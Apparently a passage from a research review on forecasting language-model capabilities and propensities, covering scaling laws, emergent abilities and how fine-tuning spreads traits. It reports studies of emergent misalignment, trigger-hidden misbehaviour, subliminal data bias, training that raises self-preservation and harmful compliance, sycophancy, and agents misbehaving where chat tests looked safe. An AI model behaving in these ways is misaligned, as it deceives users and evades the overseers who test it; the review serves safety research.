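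To forecast test scores, they added a run with 1.4 billion parameters and fitted the error rate as ε − k·e^(−γL). The table gives the relative error of the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. If a model gets 40% of questions wrong, a relative error of 25% means the forecast is off by 10 percentage points.

| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
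| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

Averages are easier to forecast partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the 17 forecasts had independent errors of similar size, the error in their average would be about a quarter of a typical individual error. That reduction is too small to explain an error of 0.05%, so luck probably played some part. With the same method, the forecast for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens was off by 3.6%. The forecast with the 0.05% error also depended heavily on the run in the fit that used the most compute, which trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Without that run, the error rose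 to 10.64%.

A good forecast of the average across tasks is little help to a developer who wants to know whether a model will be able to do one particular thing. The 17 tasks were also the more tractable of the 46 available, because Gadre and colleagues kept only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or had no visible trend. The 39% applies to this set of tasks and these fairly small models, and would probably change if either did. For example, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in another group's models, which covered only a narrow range of losses, but a clearer one in Gadre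 and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range.

The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve relating loss to performance on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to perform much better at a given loss, probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers loss on code without helping a model choose the ending of a story. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the validation text reversed which training corpus looked better.

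The same task can scale differently in two laboratories. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three followed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, for example, went up and down in the models of Gadre and colleagues but improved smoothly in the other group's. One known difference is that Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices. A developer therefore can't apply a published downstream scaling law to a new training programme without checking that it holds there.

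### How far ahead the forecasts reach

None of those 46 tasks required a model to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, ran back-tests on two that do: GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and MATH, which consists of competition problems. They used 128 problems from each and eight models from the public Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at several stages of training. The score was pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the formula was close to the one used for GPT-4:

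−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

E₀, C₀ and α all depend on k. More attempts make weak models easier to measure. If a model solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts, it will almost always fail on a single attempt, but 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

The target was the largest Pythia model at the end of its training. Schaeffer and colleagues first fitted the formula only to models trained with much less compute, then gradually added models trained with more. On GSM8K, the forecasts for 1 and 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included a model trained with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model with at least about 1/30. Above the 1/100 threshold, the error in the forecasts for 1 and 100 attempts levelled off at about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that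 size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

OpenAI's forecasts for HumanEval reached further, across a factor of 1,000. Controlling the training recipe and sorting the problems by difficulty may have helped. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such sorting. The limit they found comes from a single family of models, so it is a rough guide at best.

They also tried a formula that predicts the pass rate from the probability a model gives to a correct solution supplied with the test. On GSM8K, the formula's constants hardly changed even when it was fitted only to models that used five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. On MATH, the exponent was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use the formula on a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would first have to forecast the probability that model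 would give to the supplied solution.

Some of the error may come from assuming that every task follows the same kind of curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the curve with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 pretraining runs. Across 66 tasks, its accuracy predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve. Measured against a baseline that always guesses a task's average score in the training records, the S-curve has a skill of 0.39 on HellaSwag and the network 0.92. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the S-curve has a skill of 0.08 and the network 0.48.

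Each method had an advantage in this comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the true future loss of each model, which no real forecaster would have. They gave the network data from the first fifth of the target run, including test scores, so it can't make a forecast before training begins. About 90% of the improvement remained when the network received those scores but no loss data. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using a more flexible curve and how much came from having early data on the target model.

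A fitted curve may be much less accurate when applied to new model families. The S-curve's error was about four times as high on model families outside the fitted data as on new runs of familiar models.

### Sudden gains in ability

The worst case for a forecaster is a skill that small models lack and a larger one suddenly has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines such an emergent ability in the usual way, as one where models perform at chance until a certain scale and much better beyond it. If all the scores below that scale are at chance, a forecaster has no trend to extend.

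In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps are a "mirage" produced by how researchers score the tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the mechanism in its simplest form. An underlying score z grows steadily with scale s, as z = a log s + b, but the test records a success only when z exceeds some threshold. The recorded result therefore jumps from 0 to 1 even though z grows smoothly.

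Exact-match scoring has a similar effect. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model must get all of them right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.97, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 74%. The score stays near zero and then jumps, even though p improves steadily.

This suggests forecasting p and then converting it into a score, which is difficult for multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of the likeliest wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The larger model would get wrong a question that the smaller one got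 right. A forecaster would therefore have to predict how the probabilities of all the options change.

Some jumps also persist when researchers change the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models at many points during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam test. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures at once.

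Researchers also disagree about what should count as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The measure of emergence used in the 2023 argument gives this series a value of 8.5, which is below its threshold, so a gain of 70 percentage points in one step would not count as a jump. The survey also reports jumps on some tasks whatever the metric, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

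The mirage argument seems right about many of the reported cases but wrong as a general rule. A forecaster mainly needs a measurable signal from the small models, and a continuous metric is worth trying because it sometimes reveals one. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found can also help. Models with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar scores even if their sizes differ, so a developer who knows the loss at which earlier models acquired an ability can estimate when the next model will acquire it. Developers have no such threshold to use for an ability that no model has yet shown.

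### One recipe, different random seeds

Developers usually train one model at each size, so every point on a scaling curve comes from a single random seed. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models on addition problems with up to 35 digits, then tested them on problems with 40 digits.

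At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that did badly. A researcher who trained only one model per size could have seen a steady trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly grew gradually. The exception was at the smallest sizes, where no run succeeded until the model reached a minimum capacity, such as three layers, and some runs succeeded as soon as it did. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

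The clusters remained when answers were scored by the highest loss on any single token, which is a continuous measure, so they weren't a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. They took the version with 500 million parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all the models scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The version with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently with only 10% MMLU questions.

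This is weaker evidence about large models than the addition experiment is about small ones. The runs split mostly on whether the model had learned the answer format, and each run started from a finished model with parts reset, instead of being pretrained from scratch. A direct test would require pretraining a large model 80 times, which nobody can afford.

If large models do behave this way, a single expected score is a poor forecast. For example, if 30% of runs at the planned size would learn a skill and score 90%, while the others would score 5%, the expected score is 30.5%, and no run would come near it. A better forecast would give the chance of success and the score in each case. A developer could also easily miss the possibility of success after training only a few small models. If each of three smaller sizes has a 10% success rate and the developer trains one model at each, there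 is a 73% chance that all three fail.

### Choosing between two recipes

A developer choosing between two collections of training text only needs to predict which will produce the better model, so errors that raise or lower both forecasts equally don't matter.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, back-tested such choices. They trained 1,050 models, with three random seeds for each combination of 25 pretraining corpora and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The corpora differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, the researchers used the small models to predict which corpus would give the better average score on ten multiple-choice tests at 1 billion parameters.

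The simplest method was to train one small model on each corpus, all of the same size, and pick the corpus whose model did best. At 150 million parameters, this was right for about 240 of the 300 pairs (80%), compared with 150 expected from guessing. Because training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, a model of that size needed only about 2% of the compute of the largest ones.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and extrapolating each corpus's results to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute. This may be because extrapolation enlarges measurement errors, as in the earlier example of the misread loss. Each corpus needs its own fitted curve, so the enlarged errors don't cancel when the corpora are compared.

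Comparing models at one size, however, can't detect a crossover, in which one corpus is worse for small models but better for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw fitted trends cross, although they found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. The 80% success rate implies that crossovers did not reverse most decisions over this range. But the range is short compared with the gap to a frontier model, and all the models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the rate could be lower at larger scales or other ratios.

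A ranking is more reliable when the real differences between recipes are large compared with the variation between seeds. For some corpora, scores at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 points on most tasks. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a single run of each recipe would put two recipes in the right order about 64% of the time if the true difference were 1 point, and 96% of the time if it were 5. Wrong choices should therefore be most common between recipes that perform about equally well, where choosing the worse one makes little difference.

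The compute needed to rank corpora also differed greatly between tests. Very small models were enough to rank them by their ARC-Easy results, using 100,000 times less compute than the target. For BoolQ, almost no runs short of full size gave a useful ranking.

At small sizes, the average probability of the correct answer was at least as good a guide as accuracy, and sometimes far better. On two sets of programming problems, small models solved too few for accuracy to rank the corpora, but the probability of the correct solution ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. This supports the practical side of the mirage argument, since the continuous measure revealed differences that pass-or-fail scoring had hidden. But using probability instead of accuracy did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics tests, and accuracy tended to become the better guide as the small models' compute approached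 the target's.

More accurate forecasts of the score can still improve a ranking. Hu and colleagues' neural network picked the better of two training configurations 76.6% of the time using the first fifth of the runs, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

### Regularities across architectures

A new design has no smaller models of its own kind to forecast from, so a forecaster would like to know how much of the pattern in existing models carries over. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate each token directly to the earlier ones. Mamba and RWKV instead carry information forward in a running summary. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six models of each kind on the same text in the same order. They also included existing transformers with up to 12 billion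 parameters, and examined more than 1,400 saved stages of training in total.

Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probability that each model gave to a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it in the training text, and how close its meaning is to that of the rest of the context. In all the models, the probabilities resembled the frequencies of single words early in training, then those of pairs of words, then those of longer sequences. From the 80th training step onwards, the word probabilities of the three architectures had a correlation of at least 0.93 with one another.

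This makes it more plausible that a forecaster can predict the broad course of training for a new architecture from the text alone. It fits a result from Hu and colleagues, whose network was trained only on transformers but also forecast the scores of a model that mixes transformer and recurrent layers, when given the start of that model's training run. But the direct comparison of architectures is limited to models with 130 to 169 million parameters and 4,000 training steps.

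It also concerns the probabilities of words in ordinary sentences, not test scores or conduct. Two models could give nearly every word the same probability and still differ completely in a rare skill such as long multiplication, or in how often they falsely report having searched the web.

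## Experiments that predict what a change in training will do to behaviour

A developer who retrains an existing model usually wants to change one propensity and leave the others unchanged. Scaling laws help little here, because the model stays the same size. But the developer can examine the new data and try the same training on a cheaper model first.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known surprise from retraining is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave in many unrelated situations. Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues discovered it in models they had trained to write insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they found it by accident. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several cases in which models generalised in ways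 that surprised researchers. When Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger, it was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

A forecast that a model will misbehave needs a strict definition of misbehaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a response as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the domain of the training data. If a model trained on risky financial advice recommends a risky scheme to someone who wants to make money quickly, the response doesn't count, because the model is only repeating what it learned from its training examples.

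Predictions based on the first results would have overestimated misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, so a forecaster needs to know how long training will continue past that point. In tests with medical data, stopping training early prevented a spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

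Reading the training data is also a less reliable way to predict behaviour than one might expect. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, reports on models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. An earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code had found 4.01%, although rates from separate experiments are only roughly comparable. Superficial features of the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once. When the lengths were evened out, the models could become misaligned again.

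Even a correct forecast of the overall rate can omit the detail the developer most needs, such as which behaviours will change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a test that measures eight behaviours separately, and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours changed.

### From the training domain to other domains

Emergent misalignment looks less erratic when one compares how often a model misbehaves inside and outside the domain of its training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable) answers to legal or medical questions. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. For each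 pair of domains, the results lay close to a line

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + bΦ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and p_out the rate in another domain. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If a is −0.8 and b is 0.5, for instance, models that give unsafe medical advice 16%, 50% and 84% of the time will give unsafe advice about home repairs about 10%, 21% and 38% of the time.

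One line fitted all five models well, with an R² of at least 0.9 in each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison. (R² works like a skill score with the average outcome as its baseline.) In a harder test, which fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models departed from the pattern. For example, OLMo-3-7B had a slope b of 0.16 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

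Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line. A developer who lowers the learning rate to limit the spread of a behaviour will therefore usually reduce that behaviour in the training domain too. The choice of which layers to train, however, could change the line. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For unsafe medical advice and its spread to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the behaviour was about as common outside the training domain as inside it.

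The line has two drawbacks as a forecasting tool. It requires the rate in the training domain, which the developer doesn't know until training is over. It also requires results from other models that were fine-tuned on the same domain and tested on the one being forecast, so a developer can't use it to forecast behaviour in a domain that nobody has tested.

### Simulating the effect of the data

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a forecast that requires neither a training run nor results from other models. They first run the candidate training examples through the model as it is before the planned fine-tuning. At every layer, they record the hidden state (the list of numbers that the layer computes for a token) at the last token of each example, then average these over all the examples. The resulting vector h summarises the dataset at that layer.

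They then ask the same model test questions, and at each layer replace its hidden state x with

x + kh

where k sets the strength of the effect. The model answers with the altered states, and the share of answers that show the behaviour is the forecast. The parameters never change.

The hardest test used data with a hidden bias. People and language models had screened the examples to remove anything visibly connected to pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City, but fine-tuning on them could still change how often a model named one of these as its favourite. This effect, in which innocuous-looking data transmits a preference, is called subliminal learning. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, asked to judge the data, detected any of the four biases. The results for Qwen3-14B were as follows, with the skill measured against a guess of no change:

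| Named as favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 0.75 |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 0.69 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 0.14 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | −0.10 |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right but doesn't indicate that the model would name Reagan almost every time, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary comparison data also cut the rate for New York to 0.8%, so the fall probably came more from the fine-tuning itself than from the hidden bias. A summary of the data's content could easily miss an effect like that.

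The method did less well on safety. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that this rate would rise after training on each of four datasets, and their forecast for insecure code was within one percentage point (44.85%, against an actual 45.40%). For harmless instructions that never mentioned safety, they forecast 52.10% but the actual rate was 44.85%, so predicting no change would have been more accurate.

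These scores probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried values of k between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. For the harmless instructions, k values of 1, 2 and 3 gave forecasts of 46.90%, 52.10% and 1.10%. The forecast at k = 3 is so low because too strong an injection makes the model produce nonsense. In a pre-registered forecast, the developer would have to choose k without knowing the outcome.

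There is also some reason to doubt that adding a vector to hidden states imitates training. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a related technique, activation steering, on Qwen2.5-14B. Steering a middle layer produced much more unsafe advice than steering an early or late one. But fine-tuning only the last three layers could teach the behaviour well.

The method's main attraction is that it needs only about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning, by Wang and colleagues' estimate. On the panda data, it took 449 seconds instead of 2,519 for Qwen3-14B, and 708 instead of 7,371 for Gemma-3-12B. The forecaster needs access to the hidden states, so outsiders can't apply the method to a closed commercial model. The test data consisted entirely of biased examples, and Wang and colleagues expect mixtures of biased and ordinary data to be harder.

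### Data attribution and persona vectors

An average over the whole dataset can't tell a developer which examples to remove. Predictive data attribution tries to estimate how each example affects the trained model. In 2022 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels, which, as Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, describe them, predict the outcome of training on a subset of the data and testing on fixed examples. The researcher trains many models on random subsets and fits a formula such as

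result ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if the subset includes example i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of that example. Suppose a developer applies this to whole groups of documents, and the result is the number of false search reports per 100,000 replies. If one group has a weight of 12, leaving it out should lower the count by 12.

Estimating the weights by training many models takes far too much computation for a large language model. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, instead calculates them from a single training run. It works backwards through every step of the run to find how the final result would change if an example counted for slightly more or less. Multiplying that rate of change by the size of the planned change gives the forecast. This is a linear approximation, so it should be most accurate for small changes to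 the data. It is better suited to forecasting the effect of removing some examples from a completed run than the effect of adding an unfamiliar kind of data or changing a reward. Because it adds up the separate effects of examples, it also misses effects that they have only in combination.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from the behaviour instead of from the examples. To build one for sycophancy, a researcher has the model produce sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the same questions, averages the hidden states for each kind, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction v in the space of hidden states. The researcher can then check whether a training set points the same way by calculating the projection

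(h_data − h_model) · v / |v|

where h_data is the average hidden state over the answers in the training set and h_model the average over the model's own answers to the same prompts. A large positive value is a warning that training on this data will make the model more sycophantic. The method covers only the traits for which someone has built a vector.

Liu and colleagues tested whether such vectors can predict the effect of training on one value on a model's other values. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude. For 49 of them, they had enough data to train four base models on one value at a time, by two different methods. They then measured all 66 values in each trained model, using scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If training on one value raises adherence to another from a to a′, the effect is

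(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

which is the share of the possible improvement that took place. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is therefore an effect of 0.25. For a fall, they divide by a instead.

The prediction was that values with similar vectors would rise together. For the best methods based on hidden states, the rank correlation between similarity and effect was 0.45. Similarity between written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so a developer who judges by how similar two values sound will do hardly better than chance. Similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. This restriction lowers the achievable correlation only slightly, since a perfect predictor subject to it would have reached about 0.89.

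The vectors also gave some information about training on several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message that violated those values into the conversation and tested whether each model still kept to them. Models trained on values with more similar vectors kept to them better, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation with similarity between the values' descriptions was 0.12, which could easily have been chance.

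### Spillover among 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues compared a wider range of predictors on the same task. They chose 24 traits, such as narcissism, cooperation, risk affinity and self-preservation, and wrote at least 100 test questions for each. They then tried to strengthen one trait at a time in Qwen3.5-9B, in the base version of the same model (before its training as an assistant) and in Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods:

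- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to show the trait;
- in-context learning, which places eight example answers in the prompt;
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers;
- reinforcement learning, with a reward for answers that show the trait.

The first two methods leave the parameters unchanged. Some methods were unavailable for some models, which left 240 combinations of trait, method and model. Hunter and colleagues ran each once and excluded 24 that did not strengthen the intended trait.

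Spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's score when the researchers strengthen A. A language model acting as judge rates each answer from 0 to 100. To keep changes near the ends of the scale from looking too small, Hunter and colleagues convert a rating s into log(q / (1 − q)), with q = (s + 0.5)/101. A rise from 90 to 97 then counts nearly three times as much as one from 50 to 60. They average the results over the test questions and divide by the trait's standard deviation. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the intended one.

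The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the spillover from supervised fine-tuning:

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
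| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

The best way to predict the effects of a planned fine-tuning run is to do the same fine-tuning on another model and assume that the results will carry over. *DataDecide* similarly uses small models to choose a pretraining corpus. But all three models trained on the same 50 answers for each trait, so the correlation of 0.71 includes the effects of any quirks in those answers. This doesn't matter to a developer who plans to use exactly the same data, but it makes the figure a poor guide to the effects of other data for the same trait.

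A system prompt reaches 0.58 without any training (across two models, since the base model has no system prompt). The average effect of fine-tuning for other traits did equally well without using any information about trait A. Hunter and colleagues call this general movement drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift was strongly towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits, as though almost any fine-tuning undid part of the model's training as an assistant. For example, the model showed less care for the user and refused fewer harmful requests. Drift is therefore a harder baseline to beat than "no change", and in this table only the same fine-tuning on other models beats it. Drift may also account for part of the 0.71, to the extent that the models drift in similar ways.

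The correlation between in-context learning and fine-tuning was 0.67 for the base version of Qwen but 0.16 for the assistant version. A few examples in a prompt may therefore imitate training reasonably well for some models and be nearly useless for others.

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the test questions and the judge's instructions but saw no results. In ten versions of the task, Hunter and colleagues told it either to assume a particular theory of how models generalise or to use its own judgement. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory did clearly better than Claude's own judgement.

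The predictions from human psychology assumed that strengthening a trait would also strengthen the traits that accompany it in people. Some were very accurate. For example, training a model to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, against a prediction of 0.60. But training for narcissism hardly affected honesty and humility, which were predicted to fall a lot. Training for cooperation was predicted to make the models kinder, but it made them less agreeable, more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests (by 0.84). Training models to claim that they are sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a seemingly benign trait on a worrying one.

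Each combination ran only once, so a single effect of this kind could partly reflect the random seed, though these two had the same direction in all three models. The correlations are more reliable, since those for fine-tuning are based on up to about 1,900 measured effects. But they may overstate how predictable spillover is, because some pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap in meaning, and a forecaster gets credit for predicting that they rise together.

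### Why reinforcement learning spills over differently

Reinforcement learning on the other models best predicted the distinct pattern of spillover from reinforcement learning (0.63). Supervised fine-tuning resembled a system prompt more than it resembled reinforcement learning. The clearest difference was that spillover from reinforcement learning was more symmetric. The effect of B on A predicted the effect of A on B with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning.

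Hunter and colleagues report this difference but don't explain it. One plausible reason is that in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that another model wrote, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6. These answers carry that model's tone, length and opinions along with the intended trait. In a separate experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on neutral answers from three other models. With answers from Qwen3-8B, the changes in Llama's traits correlated at 0.90 with the differences between Qwen and Llama. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, and the Nemotron result was no better than chance.

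Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers instead. The method Hunter and colleagues used, called GRPO, compares eight of them for each prompt, and other features change to the extent that they accompany the rewarded one. In an idealised version, where training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(ηA) for a reward A and a small η, the average of another trait B changes at the rate

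dE[B]/dη = Cov(A, B)

Covariance is symmetric, so spillover between traits A and B should be roughly the same in both directions when both have the same spread. It need not be when a model is trained to imitate another model's answers. The formula also ignores how training changes a real network's behaviour on prompts outside the training set.

Fine-tuning a model on the highest-scoring of its own answers would help to test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the spillover should look more like the spillover from reinforcement learning. The explanation also suggests a quick check for the developer of the chatbot with the search bonus. The developer can score a large sample of the current chatbot's answers with the new reward and see what else the high-scoring answers have in common. This would reveal only behaviours the chatbot already shows, and probably only the early effects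 of training.

### Asking a model about its future self

Hunter and colleagues found that models had limited ability to predict the effects of their own fine-tuning. They asked each of their three models whether fine-tuning it on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They tried a direct question, a version that first explained a theory of how fine-tuning changes a model's character, and one that showed training examples instead of naming the traits. The models predicted the direction of the change correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the rank correlation between their forecasts and the actual changes was only 0.24.

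So the models showed no advantage in predicting themselves. But the comparison doesn't rule out some self-knowledge, since Claude was probably the better forecaster in general and could also read the test materials.

It may be possible to train a model to predict how fine-tuning will change its answers. In one approach, the model sees a few questions and answers from one topic, such as bad career advice, and then a question about another, such as investment. It must write the answer it would give after fine-tuning on the first topic. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on that topic and use the copy's answer as the correct one. Fifty topics give 2,500 pairs of fine-tuning topic and question topic to train on.

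In preliminary tests, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict how harmful its answers would be on topics it had not seen, and did better than the same model without the extra training. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did not beat simple averages. The method also worked for trivial preferences, where training on one kind of answer shifts another in a fairly natural way. For example, a model trained to say it wants to be an artist may also say it copes with stress by being creative. But a person who had seen a few examples could probably predict much of this too. The researchers tried and failed to reproduce more surprising cases of generalisation in models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they couldn't test whether the method would have predicted emergent misalignment before anyone knew of it.

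In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue against relying on the common practice of describing a situation to a model, asking what it would do, and treating the answer as evidence of how it would act. If the answer is meant as a prediction, it is reliable only if the model knows how it would act and reports this truthfully.

The first condition is doubtful because little in training would give a model this knowledge. Its pretraining text contains no record of its behaviour, since the text was written before the model existed, and later training seldom rewards accurate self-prediction. A description of a situation also leaves out most of the details that would affect the choice, so the model would have to consider many possible versions of the situation, and the worst outcomes may occur in only a few of them.

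The second condition fails if the model tells people what they want to hear, deceives them, or plays a character who wouldn't know the truth or wouldn't tell it. If a model gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one answer must be wrong, even without deception.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge contrary evidence. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can report doing so, and a model can learn to predict simple features of its own answers better than another model can. But describing a habit the model already has is easier than predicting one it will acquire, and both are easier than predicting what it will do in a long task with real tools. Training on real outcomes, as in the experiment with pairs of topics, partly answers the first objection because it gives the model evidence about the effects of fine-tuning. It doesn't help when the outcomes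 come from the wrong kind of test.

This last problem affects nearly all the experiments on retraining, whoever makes the forecast. Hunter and colleagues, for example, scored written answers of at most 512 tokens. An AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act, receives a stream of emails, files and error messages instead of a short description, and its choices build on one another over many steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which agents carried out harmful requests that the same models refused in conversation. In another experiment they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. A predictor that had learned only from chat tests could have correctly forecast the good behaviour in chat without warning the developer that the model would still misbehave as an agent.

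## Predictors trained on the test results of many systems

A retraining experiment measures the effect of one change to one model, so the developer has to run another experiment for each new change. Companies and public leaderboards have collected the results of many models on thousands of test questions. A predictor can learn from these results how success depends on the system and the problem, and estimate results for combinations that nobody has tested.

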